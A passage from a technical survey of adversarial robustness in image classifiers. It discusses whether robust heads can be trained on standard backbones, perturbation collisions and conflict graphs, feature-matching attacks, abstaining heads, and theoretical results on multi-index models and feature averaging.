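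The first row is the most encouraging evidence here for standard backbones. A network trained normally on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 75.1% of the robustified images, and 79.9% when the source network had a budget of 1/16, but only 58.3% of images built from another standard network's features. Standard networks therefore seem to respond to much of what robust networks respond to. But these are again clean accuracies, and a network that recognizes a dog only by its nose would also do well on the robustified images, even though an attacker could still change the nose.

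A new head could ignore the nose only if the backbone also represents the whole dog in a form that a linear head can separate from the nose. Springer and colleagues didn't refit any heads, so their results don't show whether it does. They suggest that the backbone might not represent the whole dog because networks tend to learn simple features first. Once these features predict the label well, the loss is so low that little gradient is left for learning others.

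They also predicted that perturbations made for a robust network should fool standard networks more often, because the robust network's features are more widely shared. This held on CIFAR-10 for source networks trained at small budgets. Transfer improved slightly when any wrong answer counted as a success, but greatly when the attack had to produce a particular wrong class. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a similar pattern across 36 convolutional and transformer architectures.

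However, the shared features need not be very robust. Springer and colleagues trained their best source networks against perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1/16, while the perturbations that fooled the standard networks could have a length of up to 2, about 32 times as large.

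## Perturbation collisions: limits that hold for every head

A failed probe rules out only the heads that have been trained, so ruling out every possible head requires evidence about the feature vectors themselves. Suppose an attacker can alter photographs of a dog and a ship, each within the budget, so that the backbone maps both to the same feature vector. The head receives only that vector, so it must give both images the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them.

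Such a pair of images is a *collision*. Formally, images $u$ and $v$ of different classes collide at budget ε if

$$f(u+\delta)=f(v+\delta')\quad\text{for some}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ \|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon$$

Collisions are why no head could exceed 50% robust accuracy on the single feature $x_1+10x_2$ in the two-variable example.

### What each collision costs

In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) use a *conflict graph* to calculate how much collisions limit the robustness of any head. Each image in a two-class dataset is a point in the graph, and a line joins each pair of images that collide.

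Let the head output probabilities, with $h(z)$ the probability of class $+1$ at feature vector $z$. Let $q_u$ be the lowest probability that the attacker can leave for the true class of image $u$. If $u$ has label $+1$, $v$ has label $-1$, and they collide at $z$, then $q_u \le h(z)$ and $q_v \le 1-h(z)$, so

$$q_u + q_v \le 1$$

This holds for any head, linear or not. Conversely, if some values between 0 and 1 satisfy this inequality for every line in the graph, some head achieves them. At each $z$, this head gives class $+1$ the largest $q_u$ among the $+1$ images that can reach $z$. The graph therefore determines how well the best unrestricted head can do on these images.

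For a head that gives definite answers, two joined images can't both be robustly correct. If $M$ lines in the graph share no images, every such head gets at least $M$ images wrong under attack, so its robust accuracy on $n$ images is at most $1-M/n$. With two classes and the largest possible $M$, König's theorem from graph theory implies that some head reaches this limit. Among 100 images, 30 separate colliding pairs limit every head to 70%. If all 30 collisions involve the same image, the limit is 99%, because a head can misclassify that image and still get the other 30 right.

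The limit on robust accuracy would be lowest if every two images of different classes collided. The images a head classifies robustly and correctly would then all have to belong to one class. With $K$ balanced classes, no head could beat the $1/K$ robust accuracy of always predicting the same class.

An incomplete search for collisions still gives a valid limit, since finding more lines can only lower it. But a graph with few lines doesn't show that a useful robust head exists, because the head in the converse argument fits these particular images one by one and might do badly on new ones.

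### Induced distance

Bhagoji and colleagues call the smallest budget at which two images collide their *induced distance*:

$$\varepsilon^*_f(u,v)=\min_{f(\tilde u)=f(\tilde v)}\ \max\big(\|u-\tilde u\|,\ \|v-\tilde v\|\big)$$

If the backbone maps no two images to the same vector, the attacker has to make the images themselves identical. Moving both to their midpoint does this with the smallest perturbation, which is half the distance between them.

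A backbone that discards information can make this cheaper. Bhagoji and colleagues illustrate this with images of two numbers and a layer of two ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero:

$$f(x_0,x_1)=\big(\max(x_0,0),\ \max(x_1,0)\big)$$

Let $u=(1,4)$ and $v=(9,-5)$. Their ℓ2 distance is $\sqrt{8^2+9^2}\approx 12.04$, so making $u$ and $v$ identical takes a budget of about 6.02. But an attacker with a budget of 5 can make their features identical by moving $u$ to $(4,0)$ and $v$ to $(4,-5)$, because $f$ maps both points to $(4,0)$.

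No smaller budget works. With a budget below 5, the second number of $v$ stays negative, so its second feature stays 0. To match that, the attacker has to lower the second number of $u$ by 4, which leaves less than 3 for changing its first number. The first feature of $u$ then stays below 4, while the first feature of $v$ stays above 4.

For a linear layer $f(x)=Lx+k$ and ℓ2 budgets, the induced distance has a simple formula:

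$$\varepsilon^*_f(u,v)=\tfrac12\,\|P(v-u)\|_2$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of $v-u$ that affects the layer's output. For example, two images might differ by a vector of length 10, with a component of length 6 that affects the output and a perpendicular component of length 8 that does not. They would then collide at a budget of 3 instead of 5.

Adding layers cannot increase the induced distance, because two images with the same features at one layer have the same features at every later layer.

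The distance between two clean feature vectors doesn't determine the induced distance. Suppose the only feature of a two-number image is its direction, measured as an angle. The images $(2,0)$ and $(200,0)$ have the same feature, but a change of length 1 can turn the first by up to 30 degrees and the second by only about 0.3 degrees.

### A stricter condition for linear heads

A linear head can fail even without collisions. Let $R_+$ be the set of all feature vectors that the attacker can reach from the images of class $+1$, and $R_-$ the same for class $-1$. A linear head is robust on all the images if

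$$w\cdot z+b>0 \ \text{ on } R_+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot z+b<0 \ \text{ on } R_-$$

If the first inequality holds at several points, it also holds at any weighted average of them. It therefore holds on the *convex hull* of $R_+$, the set of all such averages, and the second inequality likewise holds on the convex hull of $R_-$. A point in both hulls would have a score that is both positive and negative, so a robust head can exist only if the hulls are disjoint.

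A linear head can robustly separate two classes exactly when the convex hulls of their reachable feature sets are disjoint, provided there are finitely many images and the backbone is continuous. Disjointness is sufficient because these conditions make both hulls closed and bounded, and a flat boundary can always separate two disjoint convex sets of this kind. With more than two classes, every pair of hulls must be disjoint, but this isn't always sufficient.

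A collision is a point in both sets, so it makes their hulls overlap, but the hulls can also overlap when the sets don't. Suppose the attacker can move a single feature anywhere between −1 and 1 for class $+1$, and anywhere from −3 to −2 or from 2 to 3 for class $-1$. No images collide, and a head that thresholds the feature's absolute value at 1.5 is always right. But the hull of $R_-$ is the interval from −3 to 3, which contains all of $R_+$, so no linear head can be right on every image.

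This suggests a way to prove that no linear head is robust on a given set of images. An experimenter could collect feature vectors from any attack and use a linear program to check whether a flat boundary separates them by class. If none does, the proof is valid even for a weak attack, because the attacker can reach every vector collected.

But the proof might limit accuracy only slightly. It guarantees only one error among the images in an overlap, and an overlap in a space of $d$ features can involve up to $d+2$ images. For a ResNet-50, that could mean one error in 2,050 images. Proving a low limit on accuracy requires many separate overlaps with few images in each. Collisions are best for this because they guarantee one error in every two images.

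### Searching small networks

Bhagoji and colleagues searched for collisions in small ReLU networks, which are linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off. For a fixed pattern of active ReLUs, finding the smallest budget for a collision is a convex problem.

1. Start at the midpoint of the two images, where a collision is certain, and note which ReLUs are active.
2. Find the smallest budget that gives a collision with that pattern.
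3. Check whether switching a ReLU could lower the budget further. In the last layer, this requires the ReLU's input to be exactly zero for both perturbed images.
4. Switch such ReLUs and repeat until the budget stops falling.

The search always ends, but it may stop at a local minimum. Every budget it finds still produces a collision, so the resulting limits are valid.

They also tried a modified version of APGD at fixed budgets, but it was far less effective. They don't explain why. A likely reason is that gradient descent makes two feature vectors more and more alike but seldom exactly equal, whereas their algorithm imposes equality as a constraint.

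They applied the algorithm to two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with ℓ2 budgets from 2 to 6. The main network had layers of 300 and 200 ReLUs. For each layer, they computed the lowest adversarial cross-entropy that any head on that layer's output could achieve, and compared it with the lowest that any classifier could achieve on the raw image. This minimum can't exceed log 2, because a head with zero weights already achieves that loss.

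The minimum loss jumped at the first linear layer, which reduces 784 pixels to 300 numbers, and rose significantly again at the first set of ReLUs. The second linear layer added little, but the second set of ReLUs added more, especially in the normally trained network. Networks with half or a quarter as many units per layer were less robust. A first convolutional layer did no harm because it outputs more numbers than it receives.

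Adversarially trained networks had a lower minimum loss than standard ones at each layer. Increasing the training budget brought diminishing gains and made some layers less robust. TRADES produced a less robust first linear layer than ordinary adversarial training, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the second set of ReLUs.

Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that backbones shouldn't reduce the effective dimension of their input, which fits their results. But reducing dimension does harm only when it discards information that separates the classes. A backbone with a single output would have no collisions if that output were always the correct class, even under attack.

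Images of different classes are usually far enough apart that perturbations can't make them identical. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the distances between such images were 3 to 7 times the usual perturbation budgets in four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Apart from a few noisy examples, any collisions at those budgets must therefore come from the backbone.

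Nobody seems to have computed a conflict graph for a large backbone. The algorithm examines images pair by pair, and each step gets slower as the number of ReLUs grows. Bhagoji and colleagues say it would need to be considerably faster for ImageNet networks. It also can't handle attention, which rules out the ViT and Swin backbones in the most careful comparison of adversarially trained heads, so nobody has yet used collisions to prove that those heads had to fail.

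### A limit from mutual information

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, derive a limit that holds for every head without looking for collisions. They use the mutual information $I(X;f(X))$, which measures, in nats, how much information the features contain about the image. Learning which of ten equally likely classes an image belongs to provides $\log 10\approx 2.30$ nats.

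Let $I_{\min}$ be the lowest mutual information between perturbed images and their features that an attacker can cause within the budget. With $K$ equally common classes, their Theorem 3.4 says that every head satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{I_{\min}+\log 2}{\log K}$$

The proof fixes the perturbations that minimise the information and uses them against every head. An attacker who adapts to the head does at least as well. The features contain no more information about the label than about the image, and Fano's inequality limits how often anyone can guess the label correctly from a given amount of information.

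Zhu and colleagues estimated $I_{\min}$ for several CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. For standard networks it was close to zero, which gives a limit of

$$\frac{0+0.693}{2.303}\approx 30\%$$

The highest estimate was 1.08 nats, for an adversarially trained DenseNet, and gives a limit of

$$\frac{1.08+0.693}{2.303}\approx 77.0\%$$

The measured robust accuracy was near zero for the standard networks and about 50% for the robust ones.

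These limits are looser than they need to be. If the features carried no information under attack, no head could do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. The limit in that case is 20 points higher because of the log 2 in the formula, which simplifies a sharper version of Fano's inequality. The sharper version gives 10% in the first case and about 71.5% in the second.

A bigger problem is that Zhu and colleagues estimated the information in the *logits*, the ten class scores that the original head produces. The limits therefore apply to a new classifier that receives those scores, but a new head on the penultimate features might use information that the original head discarded.

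The theorem would probably be uninformative for the penultimate features. Its limit is 100% once $I_{\min}$ reaches $\log 5\approx 1.61$ nats, even if the information is irrelevant to the label. For example, features that revealed only which of five equally common backgrounds an image has would reach this threshold. A vector of 2,048 features could easily carry that much information, even under attack.

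The estimates also seem too low. They come from a neural network trained to maximise a lower bound on the information, so an imperfect network gives too small a figure. On clean images, Zhu and colleagues report at most 1.25 nats for standard networks. By their theorem with ε = 0, this would limit clean accuracy to 84.4%, but even the small standard network in their experiments gets 86.3%. The theorem is sound, but the ceilings of 30% and 77.0% are only estimates.

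### Adversarially trained heads on an unsupervised encoder

Zhu and colleagues also trained linear and two-layer heads on backbones that had learned from CIFAR-10 images without labels. The standard backbone learned to maximise the information between an image and its 64 features, and the robust one to maximise that information under the worst perturbations. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255, both in percent.

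| Backbone | Head training | Linear head, clean / robust | Two-layer head, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 47.01 / 0.15 | 58.77 / 0.22 |
| Standard | Adversarial | 22.79 / 10.28 | 29.75 / 15.08 |
| Robust | Clean | 50.29 / 10.98 | 62.54 / 14.06 |
| Robust | Adversarial | 43.55 / 25.15 | 52.34 / 31.52 |

On the standard backbone, the adversarially trained linear head's robust accuracy was no higher than the 10% from a constant prediction, given a standard deviation of 0.52 points over four runs. The head also lost more than half of its clean accuracy. The same kind of head on the robust backbone reached 25.15% robust accuracy.

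The two-layer head on the standard backbone scored 5 points above the floor, so the standard features may contain a little robust information that a linear head can't extract. But seven-step PGD is a weak test, and AutoAttack might well remove those 5 points. Even if the gain is real, the two-layer head was about twice as robust on the robust backbone, and adversarially training a whole network of this kind gave about 40%.

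On three other datasets, adversarial training on the standard backbone produced a linear head that predicted the same class for every input. In every run, its clean and robust accuracy were both 11.35% on MNIST, 10.00% on Fashion-MNIST and 19.59% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), which match the share of a single class in each test set. On the robust backbone, the linear head reached 30.55%, 61.33% and 30.56% robust accuracy, in the same order.

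The two-layer head again did somewhat better on standard features, reaching 16.70% on MNIST and 14.95% on Fashion-MNIST, but on SVHN it too became constant. All these backbones are small, so the results are weak evidence about whether a nonlinear head could extract more from a large one.

### Near-collisions in deep networks

For large standard backbones, the most direct evidence comes from feature-matching attacks. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) perturb a source image by at most 10/255 in ℓ∞ norm so that its features resemble those of an unrelated "guide" image. The attack uses neither the head nor the labels. They tested it on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network with 4,096 penultimate features, where it removed on average 88% of the distance between the source's features and the guide's. With a limit of 5/255, it removed 68%. Ilyas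 and colleagues later used the same kind of matching, without a limit on the change, to build their robust dataset.

The original head assigned the perturbed image to the guide's class for 95 of 100 random pairs, and never to the source's class. For several other networks, the figure was 97 to 100. In 71% of the CaffeNet pairs, the perturbed image and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space. The perturbed features look like those of an ordinary image of the guide's class, which makes it hard for any head to detect the attack.

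These are near-collisions: the features don't match exactly, so a head could in principle still separate them. But to classify both the perturbed source and the guide correctly, a linear head must place its boundary between them. The guide is then at most 12% of the original source–guide distance from the boundary, whereas the attack moved the source's features by at least 88% of that distance. The guide will therefore be easy to attack unless the attacker can hardly move its features towards the boundary.

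The guides were random, so near-collisions seem to occur between almost any two images, even when only one of them can be perturbed. If we counted near-collisions as exact collisions, the conflict graph would be almost complete, and no head could do much better than a constant prediction. The performance of heads on standard backbones is consistent with this limit, but near-collisions don't prove that it holds.

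Part of this may come from the architecture rather than ordinary training, because Sabour and colleagues got nearly the same distance ratio in CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights. The attack was less reliable on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where it sometimes needed perturbation budgets so large that traces of the guide image became visible. The evidence is therefore weaker for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

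Adversarial training makes feature matching much harder. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared standard and robust ResNet-50 backbones on ImageNet and on a subset of it. With the standard backbone, a small ℓ2 change brought one image's features close to another's. The robust backbone's features didn't match closely until the change was much larger than the training budget, and by then the changed image had begun to look like the other image.

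Newer standard backbones are also vulnerable. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, matched features on several transformers, including BEiT, Swin and the 630-million-parameter CLIP backbone inside the multimodal model ImageBind. They report success with every image they tried and no visible changes. They kept the changes small by taking small steps rather than setting a budget, so their results are hard to compare with robust accuracy at 8/255.

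They also examined the derivatives of ImageBind's 1,024 features with respect to its 150,528 inputs. At any image, at least 149,504 independent directions leave the features unchanged to first order. This is harmless by itself, since a good classifier should ignore most changes to an image. The danger comes from the few directions to which the features are sensitive. The features changed about 100 times as fast along the attack's direction as along random ones.

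### Heads that may decline to answer

A head with a "don't know" option can partly avoid this problem. When two images collide, it can abstain at their shared feature vector and so misclassify neither.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, study an attacker who can move the feature vector any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. They prove that every head that never abstains has at least one class for which the attacker succeeds on almost all images with a probability of nearly one half or more. This is because some class's region fills at most half of the volume of a large enough ball around the features. A long enough move in a random direction from an image of that class therefore has about an even chance, or better, of ending outside the region.

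Their alternative finds the nearest training image in feature space and answers with its class if the distance is below a threshold τ. Otherwise, it abstains. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training image of another class, $m$ the number of training images and $d$ the number of features. If the attacker can move along only one random line and τ is small enough compared with $r$, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

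$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r\sqrt{1-1/d}}\right)^{d-1}$$

for some constant $c$. With hundreds of features, this is tiny whenever the fraction in brackets is clearly below 1, because a random line rarely passes close to any particular point.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 512 features from a ResNet-18 trained contrastively with labels. A linear head was wrong on 5.6% of clean images and 100% of attacked ones. The abstaining head, with τ = 3 and training images too close to another class removed, was wrong on 1.9% of clean images and 2.8% of attacked ones. It abstained on 10.6% of clean images. With a backbone trained without labels, the error rates were lower, 1.1% and 1.2%, but the head abstained on a third of clean images.

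The low error rates don't imply high robust accuracy, because abstaining under attack doesn't count as an error. This attacker can always force the head to abstain by moving the features far from all the training images. A real attacker also isn't limited to a random direction, and can use feature matching to put the perturbed image right next to a guide from another class, where a nearest-neighbour head would give a wrong answer without abstaining.

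Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a more general limit on what abstention can achieve. Suppose a classifier answers correctly on clean images, and either answers correctly or abstains on images perturbed by up to ε. Then a second classifier can answer correctly, without abstaining, on images perturbed by up to ε/2. It searches all images within ε/2 of its input for one on which the first classifier doesn't abstain, and returns that answer. The search always succeeds because it includes the original image, and the answer is correct because any image it finds is within ε of the original.

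A detector that is robust at ε therefore implies a classifier that is robust at ε/2, although the search would take far too long in practice. Tramèr applied this result to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The search can also get around collisions, which no head can do, because it runs the backbone on many nearby images instead of using one feature vector.

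## When standard features are provably enough, and when they are not

Adversarially trained heads on standard image backbones have had almost no robust accuracy. But in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025) prove that for some problems, a network can be as robust as possible even if it learns its features from unmodified data and trains only its last layer against attacks. Other theorists have proved that ordinary training produces features that are easy to attack. Both results can be true because the proofs make different assumptions about the data and about what the hidden layer learns.

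### The multi-index theorem

The task is regression: predict a number $y$ from an input $x$ with $d$ entries. The *adversarial risk* of a predictor $f$ is its average squared error under the worst ℓ2 perturbation of each input:

$$\mathrm{AR}(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2\right]$$

In a *multi-index model*, the expected value of $y$ depends on the input only through $k$ weighted sums, with $k$ much smaller than $d$:

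$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=g(u_1\cdot x,\dots,u_k\cdot x)$$

The vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Let $x_\parallel$ be the $k$ numbers $u_i\cdot x$, and let $x_\perp$ be the other $d-k$ coordinates of the input. The crucial assumption is that $x_\perp$ is independent of the pair $(x_\parallel, y)$, so $x_\perp$ contains no information about the target or the $k$ numbers that determine it.

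Theorem 1 states that some predictor that uses only $x_\parallel$ has an adversarial risk at least as low as that of the best predictor in whatever class we started from. To prove it, take any predictor $f$ and average out the noise:

$$h(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(z,x_\perp)\right]$$

The proof shows that $h$ is at least as robust as $f$.

1. Split the error of $f$ into two parts, $f(x+\delta)-h(x_\parallel+\delta_\parallel)$ and $h(x_\parallel+\delta_\parallel)-y$.
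2. Weaken the attacker, who now has to leave $x_\perp$ alone and choose $\delta_\parallel$ knowing only $x_\parallel$ and $y$. This can only lower the risk of $f$.
3. Average the squared error over $x_\perp$. By independence, $x_\perp$ has the same distribution whatever $x_\parallel$ and $y$ are, so the first part of the error averages to zero. The cross-term in the square therefore vanishes, leaving the average square of the first part plus the square of the second.
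4. Drop the square of the first part, which can't be negative. This leaves

$$\mathrm{AR}(f)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta_\parallel\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(h(x_\parallel+\delta_\parallel)-y\big)^2\right]$$

5. The right-hand side is the adversarial risk of $h$ against the full attacker. Since $h$ ignores $x_\perp$, changing $x_\perp$ achieves nothing and only uses up budget.

The conclusion also holds beyond regression with squared loss. Suppose we replace $x_\perp$ with a constant $c$, giving the predictor $f(x_\parallel,c)$. If we draw $c$ from the distribution of $x_\perp$, the average adversarial risk of these predictors equals the risk of $f$ against an attacker who does not change $x_\perp$, so at least one value of $c$ does at least as well as $f$. This argument works for any loss, including the 0-1 loss, so the conclusion covers robust accuracy too. It does require independence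 and the ℓ2 norm.

### From the theorem to a trained head

Theorem 1 identifies the directions that a robust predictor needs, but a network still has to learn them. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues train a network with one hidden layer, $a^\top\sigma(Wx+b)$, in two phases. They first learn the weights $W$ with standard training. They then freeze $W$, draw the biases $b$ at random, and choose the last layer $a$ that minimises the adversarial risk on new samples.

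This requires the rows of $W$ to cover the whole relevant subspace, meaning that for every direction in it, some minimum share of the neurons must point almost exactly that way. Because the biases are random, the neurons switch on at different places, so a linear head can combine them into almost any function of the $k$ numbers. The frozen layer therefore has directions from standard training but new biases, whereas an ordinary robust probe keeps the backbone's biases too.

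The number of samples needed for the second phase depends on $k$, ε and the desired precision, but not on $d$. Finding the directions takes more samples. When the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a polynomial of a single weighted sum, the total sample count grows in proportion to $d$. With several directions, the bound grows as $d^2$. Robust learning then needs about as much data as standard learning. The result assumes an exact solution to the head's training problem, and the paper leaves the computation of that solution to future work.

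They tested the recipe with 100 neurons and ε = 1. The targets were a ReLU, a tanh and a quadratic function of $u\cdot x$, where $u$ is the single relevant direction in 100 dimensions. Adversarially training both layers from random weights did considerably worse than starting with all the first-layer weights equal to $u$. When the network had to find $u$ by standard training first, the result was less accurate but still considerably better than adversarial training from scratch. The comparison counts only adversarial training steps, so it slightly favours the networks that were given $u$ or learned it beforehand. But every step used fresh samples, so a shortage of data can't explain why adversarial training from scratch did badly.

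The theorem guarantees the lowest possible risk, but that risk may still be high. If the relevant directions are all fragile at the chosen perturbation budget, the best head may do little better than a constant prediction.

### What changes without independence or the ℓ2 norm

Independence fails in the earlier two-variable example. The fragile $x_2$ determines the label on clean data, so it is the only relevant direction. But a robust classifier needs $x_1$, which also correlates with the label. A backbone that kept only the relevant direction would discard $x_1$.

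An appendix to the paper gives a milder example. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the target is $u\cdot x$, and the predictors are linear, $w\cdot x$. The most robust weights have the form

$$w^*=(\Sigma+cI)^{-1}\,\Sigma u$$

where $c$ depends on the budget. If the two input variables have variances 9 and 1, $u$ weights them equally and $c=1$, then $w^*$ shrinks the first weight to 0.9 of its original value and the second to 0.5. The robust predictor relies more on the variable with the larger spread, because a perturbation of fixed size matters less there. A backbone that outputs only $u\cdot x$ can't support this predictor.

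The last step of the proof fails for the ℓ∞ norm. Let $u=(0.8,\,0.6)$. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can change $u\cdot x$ by $1.4\varepsilon$ by moving both coordinates the full amount. An attacker who has to leave $x_\perp$ alone must move along $u$ itself, and can change $u\cdot x$ by only $1.25\varepsilon$. Leaving $x_\perp$ alone therefore weakens the attacker even against a predictor that ignores $x_\perp$. Subtracting the same amount from the size of each entry of $u$ then gives the most robust linear weights, for example $(0.7,\,0.5)$, which point in a slightly different direction from $u$.

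Without label noise, a small enough ℓ∞ budget leaves $u$ optimal in both Gaussian examples. The change of direction therefore requires a larger budget or some label noise, although the appendix places it at small budgets. The effect also disappears if each relevant direction is a single pixel value, because an ℓ∞ attacker can change one pixel value fully without touching the others.

### Training that merges the directions

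*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses data that satisfy the independence assumption, but on which standard training still produces features that are not enough for a robust head. The data consist of $k$ clusters with perpendicular centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, each of length $\sqrt d$. An input is a random centre plus Gaussian noise, $x=\mu_j+\xi$. Some clusters belong to class $+1$ and the rest to class $-1$. The label depends on the input only through the $k$ numbers $\mu_j\cdot x$, and the noise in all other directions is independent of them. Theorem 1 therefore applies, so a robust classifier needs only these $k$ numbers.

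The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, half with a fixed positive output weight and half with a fixed negative one. Gradient descent from small random weights makes the positive neurons nearly identical, each pointing along the sum of the positive centres, $S_+$. Each negative neuron points along the sum of the negative centres, $S_-$. The resulting classifier is almost perfect on clean data, but an ℓ2 perturbation of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ brings its robust accuracy close to zero. Theorem G.2 proves this for an idealised network whose neurons are exactly these sums, with any biases, provided the network is accurate on clean data. The attack moves the input along $S_- - S_+$, which lowers every positive neuron and raises every negative one.

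A much more robust network exists for the same data. It has one neuron per cluster, each with a threshold halfway to the centre:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j\in +}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mu_j\cdot x-\tfrac d2\big)-\sum_{l\in -}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mu_l\cdot x-\tfrac d2\big)$$

It withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/3$. Small pushes towards many wrong clusters no longer add up, because each one stays below its neuron's threshold.

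Could a new head rescue the merged network? Suppose each class has $k/2$ clusters. The hidden layer then amounts to two features, $p=\mathrm{ReLU}(S_+\cdot x)$ and $q=\mathrm{ReLU}(S_-\cdot x)$. Apart from noise, every input of class $+1$ has features $(d,0)$ and every input of class $-1$ has $(0,d)$. Since $S_+$ and $S_-$ are perpendicular and have length $\sqrt{kd/2}$, changing $p$ and $q$ by $d/2$ each takes a perturbation of length

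$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{d/2}{\sqrt{kd/2}}=\sqrt{\frac dk}$$

An attacker with this budget can move both classes to $(d/2,\,d/2)$, which is a collision. With a slightly larger budget to allow for noise, almost every pair of inputs from different classes collides. No head of any kind can then have much more than 50% robust accuracy, and the original head is already as robust as these features allow.

The real neurons differ slightly from one another, and a head with huge weights might amplify the differences. A linear head would gain little from this. Wherever all the neurons are active, it computes a linear function $w\cdot x+b$ of the input. If $w$ has length 1, the squares of the $k$ numbers $w\cdot\mu_j$ add up to at most $d$, so they can't all be large. At a budget of $3\sqrt{d/k}$, a linear function can be robustly right on at most about 53% of the clusters, barely more than it would get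 right by always predicting one class.

Separating the clusters would not be enough to make a linear head robust either. If each neuron responds to one cluster but has no threshold, an attacker can still raise all the wrong neurons slightly, and the head adds up these small changes. The table shows how large a perturbation the best linear head can withstand on noise-free cluster centres, with an example for $d=10{,}000$ and $k=100$.

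| Frozen hidden layer | Perturbation withstood | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Merged neurons | $\sqrt{d/k}$ | 10 |
| One neuron per cluster, no threshold | $\sqrt{2d/(k+2)}$ | 14 |
| One neuron per cluster, threshold $d/2$ | at least $\sqrt d/3$ | 33 |

The thresholds make most of the difference, which is why it matters that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues draw new biases before training the head.

More detailed labels can prevent the merging. When Li, Pan and colleagues train a network to predict the cluster instead of the class, each neuron aligns with a single centre. Adding up the predicted cluster probabilities within each class gives a classifier that is robust to perturbations of size proportional to $\sqrt d$. Converting scores to probabilities is a nonlinear step that serves the same purpose as the thresholds.

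The theorem on merging requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, which is far from any realistic image dataset. In simulations, though, the neurons also merged with $k=10$ and $d=3{,}072$, even with 50,000 training samples. The merging depended on small initial weights and a small learning rate. Adversarial training partly separated the clusters, but less than detailed labels did.

The same study found merging in a trainable head on frozen features. It replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network and grouped the ten classes into two. The new head's neurons averaged the original classes when trained on the two-class labels, but kept them separate when trained on the ten-class labels. A more flexible head can therefore introduce merging itself if it trains only on clean data.

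### Robust features that stay small

In the cluster model, all directions are equally fragile. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) instead studies data where each class has both a robust and a fragile feature. A few of an image's many patches contain the robust feature of its class, $u_y$, with a large strength α, and most contain the fragile one, $v_y$, with a small strength β. The ℓ∞ attacker's budget is large enough to erase $v_y$, or replace it with the fragile feature of another class, but too small to erase $u_y$.

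Either feature is enough for perfect clean accuracy, so the outcome depends on which one gradient descent learns first. In the simplified analysis, the weights of each filter for class $i$ have the form $A u_i+B v_i$. The activation function is cubic for small inputs, so early in training $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A^2\sum\alpha^3$ and $B$ at a rate proportional to $B^2\sum\beta^3$, where each sum runs over the patches that contain the corresponding feature.

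Their simulation had one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen fragile patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. If $A$ and $B$ start at the same small value and follow these growth rates, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ becomes large. The network then classifies the training images correctly, the loss is close to zero, and neither coefficient grows much further. Li and Li prove that standard training on such data gives nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

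In adversarial training, the fragile feature also grows first. But once $B$ is large enough for the attacker to exploit, the attack cancels the fragile feature, and increasing $B$ further no longer lowers the loss. The attacker can remove only a small part of the robust feature, so that feature keeps growing and eventually dominates.

The theorem doesn't show whether a new head would help, because the output weights in this model are fixed. Standard training leaves the robust coefficient small but not zero, and a head could give large weights to the filters where it is relatively strong. But if a filter's robust coefficient is still near its initial size, about $1/\sqrt d$ for patches of $d$ numbers, the filter also has random initial weights of that size on all the other numbers. The robust feature then contributes about $\alpha/\sqrt d$ to the filter's input, while an ℓ∞ attacker who changes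 every number at once can shift that input by about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Unless α is about $d$ times as large as ε, or further training removes the random weights, giving the filter a large output weight mostly amplifies the attack.

This model also meets the independence condition, because everything except the class features is independent noise. The ℓ∞ norm causes no problem either, because each feature occupies a single coordinate. But as in the cluster model, the premise that standard training recovers all the relevant directions fails. Either feature predicts the label on clean images, so training stops before it has properly learned the robust one.

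### Small mixtures in the hidden weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) are more optimistic about what standard training learns. In *Feature Purification*, they argue that it already finds most of each robust feature and that adversarial training only has to clean the features up. However, this cleanup happens in the hidden weights, which a new head trained on frozen features can't change.

In this data model, an input is a combination of $d$ perpendicular patterns, $x=Mz$, possibly with noise. Only about $s$ of the coefficients in $z$ are non-zero, and each of these is at least $1/\sqrt s$ in absolute value. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients, $w^*\cdot z$, with weights of roughly equal size.

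Without noise, this label depends on a single direction of the input, so a linear classifier can be perfect on clean data. But the attacker can change all $d$ coefficients slightly, and the changes add up in the weighted sum, so a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$ can flip most predictions. A classifier that first sets small coefficients to zero can withstand perturbations up to nearly $1/\sqrt s$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $s=25$, these lengths are about 0.01 and 0.2, ignoring constant factors.

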